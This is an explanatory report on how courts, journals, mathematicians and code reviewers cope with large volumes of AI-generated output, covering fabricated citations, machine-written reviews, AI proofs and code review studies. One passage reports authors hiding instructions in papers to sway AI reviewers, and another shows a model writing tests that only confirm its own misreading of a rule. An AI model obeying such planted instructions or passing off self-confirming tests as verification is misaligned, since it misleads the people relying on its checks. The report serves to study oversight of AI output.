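In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, published as *The state of AI* in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% of it or less. These are respondents' estimates from mid-2024, and "review" could mean anything from tracing every source to a quick glance.

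In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Someone who did this once counts the same as someone who does it every day, so the figure doesn't show how much output goes unchecked. The survey also didn't measure how much of the unchecked output was wrong, or whether the errors mattered. An organisation that checks only 20% of its output may be checking enough if that includes everything it uses to make spending decisions.

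The Australian review also contains an example of more careful use. Before using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the welfare system's code, Deloitte gave the department a written proposal covering the method, the risks and how to reduce them. The department assessed and agreed to the proposal, and hosted the tool on its own systems. None of the errors the journalist listed concerned this work, though that doesn't prove the code analysis was right. Both sides knew about the analysis and had considered what could go wrong, whereas nobody had asked the department about using AI to complete the footnotes.

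## Courts, journals and mathematics under more submissions than they can check

Courts and scientific journals spend much of their time examining what other people submit, and mathematicians accept a result only after colleagues have examined its proof. These practices developed when a brief, a paper or a proof took days or years to write, which kept the number of submissions roughly within what reviewers could check. A language model can now write any of the three in minutes or hours.

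| | Courts | Journals | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Opposing lawyers, judges and their clerks | Editors, reviewers and screening software | Specialists, and proof checkers such as Lean |
| Who pays | The other side and the taxpayer | Publishers, and reviewers with their time | Mathematicians with their time, and whoever writes the checkable code |
| How errors surface | Somebody looks up a case and can't find it | Software flags a reference, or a researcher sees a citation to a paper they never wrote | A reader finds a gap, or the proof checker rejects a step |
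| What escapes | False citations that nobody looks up | One or two false references in an otherwise normal paper | Errors in proofs without checkable code |

### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the judge, who ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers then supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel's ruling that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and found bad faith because of "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. The lawyers' first mistake was relying on ChatGPT,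 but they could probably have avoided the bad-faith finding by admitting this when the airline objected.

The airline's lawyers had a good reason to look up every citation, since a false one weakens the other side's case. Courts rely mainly on this checking by opponents, who pay for it themselves. Judges and their clerks also find errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk noticed invented quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the motion, so the argument had some merit despite the false quotations.

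Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with such errors. It listed 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 by that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). As of 23 November 2026, the total was 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

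New cases now seem to be arriving more slowly. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but part of the fall is probably due to delayed recording. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the database's update of 10 October, 150 more than about six weeks earlier. Only 117 cases are listed for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. Recent quarters will probably gain more cases, although the third would need another 86 to match the first.

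People without a lawyer account for most of the American cases. Of 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The split was almost the same in October 2025, when Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 160 cases involving self-represented people (58%) and 114 involving lawyers.

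Pfefferkorn also looked up the law firms in those 114 cases. About 90% were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. That share fits the explanation that overworked lawyers without support staff are the most likely to skip checks, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the country's litigation such firms handle. Large firms may also have more people to catch an invented case before it reaches the court.

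Someone without a lawyer may be unable to check a citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that many American decisions are available only through paid databases. In Canada, a free public database covers most court opinions, so a court can fairly expect anyone to look up a case. False citations still reach Canadian courts. Charlotin's database had 173 Canadian cases in June 2026, second only to the United States, according to The Straits Times.

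Counts for the same country can differ widely. Charlotin had found 59 British cases by the same month, while *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October. The tracker covers four more months and includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

### What the court figures leave out

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on fabricated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. An entry may record a warning rather than a penalty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the true number of such cases is probably much higher: many fabrications go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most rulings come from state trial courts whose decisions are hard to find online.

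These losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts and opponents notice a third of the filings with fabricated citations, judges mention half of those in a decision, and half of those decisions are easy to find. The database would then contain one in twelve such filings, and its 2,334 cases would represent about 28,000. A fall in entries could also mean that judges have tired of writing about the problem or that the remaining errors are harder to see.

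Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A clerk can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to learn that a brief misdescribes it. Misleading descriptions therefore probably make up more than 26% of the errors in filings. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a similar concern from a legal scholar whose research found the number of cases falling.

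Charlotin doesn't consider the problem major, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The database had 526 American cases for 2025, according to Legal Reader, while Liu and colleagues put the number of civil cases pending in federal courts that year at 633,000. Even if all 526 had been federal, that would be fewer than one in a thousand. This suggests that detected fabrications are not overwhelming the courts, but it doesn't measure how many go undetected, or how much time judges and opponents now spend looking up citations that turn out to be real.

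The time needed to check citations may be growing even where fabrication isn't. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. In a January ruling quoted by The Straits Times, Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that invented cases waste the opposing party's time and money as well as the court's.

A fabrication in a judge's own order is harder to stop, because the remaining check is for a party to object or appeal. Charlotin's entry for a January 2026 decision of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, lists a judge as the person who used AI, with four fabricated cases. Two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, said in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025 that staff in their chambers had used AI to draft rulings that the judges later withdrew. Lawyers in the two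 cases had pointed out the errors. Nobody has measured how often fabrications reach judges' orders, and a losing party without a lawyer would be less likely to notice one.

### How accurate legal research tools are

AI products for lawyers search a collection of real decisions before they answer but, like other AI search tools, they may still misstate what they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Pfefferkorn lists the products as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it, so invented cases may be a minority of these errors. They tested versions from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about today's products.

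In a newer test, Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT about 100 requests each to draft legal text, then looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one invented citation, assuming the errors are independent. The test did not cover paid products or the several models OpenAI has released since, but many people without lawyers presumably use whatever is free.

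The 17% to 33% is the share of whole answers with any serious error, while the 6.57% is the share of individual citations that don't exist, so the lower figure does not show that free chatbots are more reliable than lawyers' tools. Vaquill describes an April 2026 appeal, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer had used a specialist tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

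### Invented references in journals

Unlike a court, a journal has no opposing side to check citations. An editor sends a paper to a few reviewers, usually unpaid, who assess its methods and conclusions and have little reason to look up every reference. Sometimes the researcher named in a false reference finds the error, which can't happen if the author is invented too. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, received an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited his work. The title resembled that of a paper he had posted online in 2021, but the reference named the wrong journal and its link led elsewhere. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that a co-author blamed a language model's suggestion, and that the journal corrected the reference two months after Cabanac reported it.

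Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined papers from three language technology conferences and confirmed at least one untraceable reference in 20 of 7,236 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 of 10,606 from 2025 (2.59%). These rates are often repeated as if they were the share of all papers with a possibly fabricated citation. Language technology researchers build language models and use them heavily, so the rates are a poor guide to science as a whole.

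Their method shows why detection needs people. Software extracted about 740,000 references from the papers and picked out those that seemed to cite the field's own conferences or arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. It then searched several databases for each title and flagged the reference if no title there was at least 90% similar. The researchers looked up the flagged references by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no such work, or found only a similar work that differed from the reference in at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers.

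Software flagged references in 2,950 papers, but Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in only 295 of them. Many of the other 2,655 were flagged because the software misread the PDF or because a real title differed slightly from the database's version. Papers with several flagged references were much more likely to contain a fabrication.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
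|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

An editor who investigated only papers with four or more flags would check 77 papers and find fabrications in most of them, but would miss 236 of the 295 papers with a confirmed fabrication. Automatically rejecting every flagged paper would turn away nine papers without a fabrication for each paper with one. No threshold avoids both problems, so someone has to look up the doubtful references.

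Naddaf and Quill met the same difficulty in a broader sample. Their news team at *Nature* worked with Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software, to screen more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. They then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22 the references were genuine, and the other 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in other languages. If the rate of 65 in the full sample held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The real rate in the sample may well be higher, because the team did not check the few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky.

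Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid the problem of false alarms by estimating the total number of fabricated references instead of judging each one. They tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers to known works, and measured how far the unmatched share rose above its level before ChatGPT. To use invented numbers, if 1% of references had no match in 2021 because of typing errors and obscure sources, and 1.3% have no match now, the method attributes the extra 0.3% to language models. From the actual increase, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

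*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), an audit published in the Lancet, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and confirmed fabrications one by one. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. HealthDay puts the audit's total at 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, far fewer than Zhao and colleagues' estimate of about 8,140 in August 2025 alone for the biomedical collection they studied.

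The two estimates of fabricated references per 10,000 differ about twentyfold. HealthDay's figures imply roughly 1.3 in late 2025, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if it failed every filter, so they probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate it. The excess is larger in fields where authors seem to use language models more, which supports their estimate. The size of the problem is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, though both studies found a steep rise.

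Zhao and colleagues also estimated that 78.8% of the fabricated references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't routinely audit reference lists. They then checked the published versions of 2,241 biology papers that had unmatched references when posted on a similar website, and 85.3% of the fabrications were still there. This comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected, including any rejected because of their references, so it may understate how many fabrications journals catch.

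Rejections for fake references seem to be common. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for this reason. Grounded AI's chief executive said its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. The company benefits from saying screening works, but its figure and Johnston's together suggest that journals stop many of the worst papers and rarely repair the ones they accept.

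Most fabrications that reach print stay there. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, and added, "Most people assume someone is checking". Later authors copy the fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. An author who searches for such a title will find it listed, so one of the quickest checks is becoming less reliable.

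None of these methods detects when a real paper is cited for a claim it does not contain. Zhao and colleagues note that an invented title is the easiest form of the problem to detect.

### Reviews written by machines

Fortune (2026) mentions a study in which more than half of researchers were likely to be using AI tools when they reviewed papers. That figure includes people who only have a model correct their English, so it does not measure how many reviews a machine wrote.

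Two analyses estimated how common machine-written text is in reviews for AI conferences. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), compared the wording of reviews from several conferences with that of reviews known to come from people and from language models. They estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as fully machine-written. Pangram's figure depends on how often its software misclassifies human-written reviews, and neither result applies to fields where fewer people use language models.

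Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that instructions aimed at AI reviewers have turned up in published papers, so some authors evidently expect a machine to read their work. Such instructions have no effect on a human reviewer but may sway a model that reads the whole file. If authors and reviewers both hand their work to a model, a journal can publish a paper that no person has examined closely, even though its records show the usual number of reviews. Retraction Watch also reports that editors of a higher-education journal wrote an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors.

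A model's review isn't necessarily worse than a hurried person's, since a model might catch a statistical error that a tired reviewer would miss. The evidence above covers how many reviews involve models, not how good they are, so it can't show whether peer review has become less accurate.

### Proofs that arrive faster than readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), drawing on Retraction Watch, explains that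 a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this figure covers only problems found within days, so it does not measure the error rate.

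About 42% of the main results came with code that a proof checker can verify, according to Infobae. Those results are largely settled as true, and referees don't have to search their proofs for small errors. People have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reports. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the computer-checked manuscripts first.

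False proofs, like false references, mislead people who trust them, but the larger difficulty in mathematics is that people can't absorb the mostly true results fast enough. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a computer-checked proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

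As with checking in the earlier sections, understanding a result can take much longer than generating it. At three hours each, 372 results would take about 1,100 hours of computing, which a company can run in parallel. If a specialist needed a 40-hour week to understand each result, an invented and probably optimistic figure, the total would be 14,880 hours, or about eight years of work for one person. Specialists could share that work, but only a few people in the world may be qualified to read a given proof, and they have their own research to do.

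Poor writing makes the backlog worse. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other researchers better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

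Other proofs from the same autumn are too long for any one person to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it a day after the announcement. Until recently, a long proof could go unaccepted because nobody could certify it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recalls that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres but couldn't certify all of it, so Hales sought a computer check. Software can now certify a long proof almost at once, and any explanation of it comes later.

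Someone still has to confirm that the code proves the theorem people care about. When OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound, five physicists checked that the statement in about a million lines of code matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

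The code and the written proof can also differ. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team studied OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and found that the code did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. If the code does contain a solution, the theorem still holds, but a student who works through the paper won't learn the argument that the computer checked.

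Mathematicians disagree about how much the lack of understanding matters. Terence Tao, one of the field's most prominent researchers, argued in October that solving problems is only a means to wider ends, and that pursuing it alone now harms the subject. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, went further and described the October release as a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

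The association's complaint is strongest about the burden on other people. A mathematician halfway through one of the 372 problems has to read the relevant manuscript, however badly written, to find out whether anything is left to do. The complaint is weaker as a reason to withhold the results, because a correct theorem that nobody has read yet misleads no one, and an engineer or physicist may be able to use it without following the proof. A more accurate model would produce fewer false proofs but would not reduce the backlog of unread manuscripts. Clearer writing would help, as would paying people to read, and OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences for that purpose.

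## Reviewing code written by models

Programmers on a team check each other's work much as journals check papers, but many times a day. A programmer proposes a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can read before anyone merges it into the main code. A reviewer then approves it, asks for revisions or rejects it.

### What code review does

Finding defects is only one purpose of review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists spreading knowledge, introducing newcomers to the code and keeping a team aware of what is changing. When the programmer who wrote a bank's interest calculations leaves, a colleague who reviewed the changes can take over. An approval also records a second person the team can ask when a change breaks.

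Reading someone else's code is slow because the reasons for it aren't in the code. A sixty-line change may call functions in a dozen other files. The reviewer has to find out what each function does, which unusual inputs could break the change and why the author chose this approach. Authors learn most of this while writing, so reviewers save time by asking them. Reviewers also read more quickly when they know an author is careful. Neither shortcut works well if a model wrote the code and the submitter never worked through it.

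### How much code models write

Anthropic's amended stock-market filing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In May, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at over 80%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's figure in April was 75% of new code, up from 50% the previous autumn.

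Shares elsewhere seem to be lower, though the available figures are older. In a survey by the software company Sonar, also reported by EconoTimes, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites a study in *Science* that put the share at about 29% for American Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. These percentages measure different things. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing doesn't define a "contribution" or explain how much of the code people edited before using it.

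The amount of code matters more to reviewers than the share written by models. According to the filing, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a colleague needed half an hour to read an engineer's daily code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take more than 22 hours. Anthropic sells coding tools and has cautioned that counting lines overstates productivity, but reviewing even a tenth of that increase would take up a large part of a reviewer's day.

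### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens to code review when developers use AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of coding tools.

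The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, and most of the gain built up as developers used the tools more. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have simply split their work into smaller pieces.

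Total volume grew 3.1 times because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The last two columns of the table convert He and colleagues' percentages into counts per 100 pull requests submitted in early 2025. The percentages are approximate, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| Type of review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Count before | Count by April 2026 |
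|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 50% | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and wrote comments on about two-thirds more, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals with no written comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had already used up their capacity for careful checking.

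The split between silent approvals and written comments is only a rough guide to how carefully reviewers read, because a reviewer may approve silently after an hour of careful reading or leave a trivial comment. He and colleagues also found signs that reviewers took machine-written code seriously when they did discuss it. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

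The company kept up by sending fewer changes through that slower process. Among merged pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the delay fell back because a growing share no longer waited for a person to comment.

### What the revert rate can and cannot show

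The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. If reviewers had been stopping serious faults and then stopped looking, the share of reverts should soon have risen. Its fall is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes were somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code within a week, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature there, by nearly the same margin. The extra bug fixes were probably a result of their being busier in general rather than having more of their own mistakes to repair.

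A stable rate can still mean more broken software, because there are more changes to go wrong. Estimates by He and colleagues for the level of AI use in April 2026 put reverts per developer at 1.4 times what they would have been without AI, pull requests overall at 1.8 times, and bug fixes at 2.6 times. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported faults, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

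Reverts also reveal only the faults that somebody notices and handles by undoing the change. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Developers often correct a small fault instead of reverting the whole change. Code that is hard to understand slows every later change without causing a revert. AI-labelled pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, which left only about five months for slow problems to appear before the study ended.

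The results also come from one company, whose generous budgets and many new projects make it a favourable case. Output rose 44% in its newer code but only about 12% in its older code, and the gain in older code was not statistically significant.

### Review in public projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written and submitted by themselves to fairly popular public projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had only machine reviews, so 84% had no record of a person examining the code.

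That figure is easy to misread because it includes no comparison with human-written code. Duma and colleagues made a fairer assessment by comparing model-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects.

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Some human took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only humans reviewed, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
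| Human comments that gave an agent instructions | 26% | 2% |

People took part about equally often whether a person or an agent wrote the code. In the remaining projects, by subtraction, a person took part in only about 10% of agent-written pull requests. The 84% is therefore probably due as much to the kind of project that uses agents as to any special leniency towards them. The data also don't capture reviews in which a maintainer looks at a change and merges it without commenting.

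The human comments did differ in form. About a quarter of reviewers' comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failing test. A reviewer who writes such an instruction may have read the code closely or only seen a red warning. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "thanks" as human review, so the 30% is an upper limit on how often people left a recorded assessment of the code.

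Review habits may have changed since. Agarwal and colleagues followed public projects and found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. Duma and colleagues used a dataset first published in 2025, which probably captured the early period, and they also counted changes that nobody merged. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which individual reviewers became laxer with experience, approving more and commenting less.

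The disagreement comes partly from who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. For human-written changes, the author was the only person to do so in 21.5% of cases. People review agents' code more often than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. The developer's own check is useful for finding obvious bugs but does less to spread knowledge of the code, because nobody else learns about it.

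Automated reviewers leave a similar gap. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects and found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why the author had done something, discussed tests and explained how the project worked. Developers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggested changes and 16.6% of AI reviewers'. Developers may have ignored some good suggestions, and the data end in November 2025, so newer tools may do better.

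Pull requests that only machines review are also less likely to be merged. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that projects merged 45% of these, compared with 68% of those that only people reviewed. The paper attributes the difference to noisy comments from the machines, but its data don't establish this. Maintainers may have left certain changes to the machines because they had no interest in them.

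### Whether reviewers are more careful with AI code

Reviewers say they are more cautious with AI-written code than with human-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they needed more evidence before approving AI-written code. The share who would block a change if they still had doubts rose from 19.4% for human-written code to 43.9% for AI-written code. For AI-written code, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review, compared with 14.6% for human-written code, because they couldn't tell who understood the code and would look after it.

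It is less clear how people review code under test conditions. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds for real pull requests, the larger changes that agents submit are a bigger danger than any misplaced trust in AI. At He and colleagues' company, AI-labelled changes had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes.

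The survey and the experiment don't strictly contradict each other, because a reviewer may sincerely intend to demand more evidence and still approve a long change late in the afternoon with ten more waiting. Skitka's simulator students and the airline pilots in the first section also failed to act on what they knew.

### Defects, security and maintainability

Studies of the code itself disagree, partly because they measure different things. Rahman and colleagues cite a 47-participant experiment by Perry and others in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. This is worrying for reviewers because a confident author is less likely to ask for a careful review. But the experiment used a model several generations old, so it is weak evidence about how many security flaws current models introduce.

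Evidence on maintainability (how easily other people can later understand and change the code) points both ways. He and colleagues cite the following results from earlier studies:

- Open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up for a while, but their code became more complex over a longer period.
- Agents' code went through more rewriting after it was merged than human code did.
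- AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of the code and their sense of owning it.
- In a controlled experiment, developers who had to extend code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain than other code.

The controlled experiment is the better test of whether AI-assisted code is harder to work with line for line, because it can compare similar tasks. But it can't measure what happens when a project takes in far more code than before. A project that doubles in size usually becomes more complex, even if each new function is as clear as the old ones. Both kinds of result could therefore be right, since a developer may find a piece of generated code readable yet struggle with a program that has grown faster than anyone could learn it.

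In Zhong and colleagues' study, code grew more in size and complexity when developers adopted an AI reviewer's suggestion than when they adopted a human's. Extra code is sometimes justified, for instance if it handles an input that would otherwise crash the program, but the measurements don't distinguish such code from padding.

Companies that build the models report more favourable results. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagreed. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's later study of its workforce found no signs of declining code quality. These are useful observations from people who work with the code every day, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer and has not published data that outsiders could check.

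Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer over old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so automated review clearly adds something to human review. But it would have missed the rest, which is a reason to be careful about the 99 in the table above that no human reviewed.

### Why passing tests can mislead

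Programmers usually check code by writing tests as well as reading it. Tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They take almost no effort to run, but how well they make up for a shortage of reviewers depends on where the right answers come from.

Suppose the transport ministry asks a model for a program that counts the bridges in urgent need of repair. The engineers' manual defines these as bridges with a condition score of 2 or lower. The model misreads the rule and writes a program that counts only bridges with scores below 2. If 140 bridges score 1 and another 270 score 2, the program reports 140 instead of 410.

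The ministry then asks the same model for tests. The model writes three, which check that a bridge scoring 1 counts and that bridges scoring 2 and 3 do not. The program passes all of them, and a coverage tool, which measures how much of the code the tests run, reports 100%. But the test for a score of 2 repeats the misreading, so the tests only confirm that the program follows the model's version of the rule. An engineer would have exposed the error in a few minutes by writing a test from the manual for a bridge scoring 2.

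The size of the effect depends on how many errors the code and the tests share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 changes contain an error and that tests written by somebody else catch 8 of them. Of the 92 changes that pass, 2 are wrong, or about 2%. Now suppose that the model also writes the tests, and that half of its errors come from misreading the request. The tests miss those 5 errors and catch 4 of the other 5, so 6 of the 96 changes that pass are wrong, or about 6%. Passing the tests still lowers the risk of an error from 10%, but the remaining risk is nearly three times what a reviewer used to independent tests would expect.

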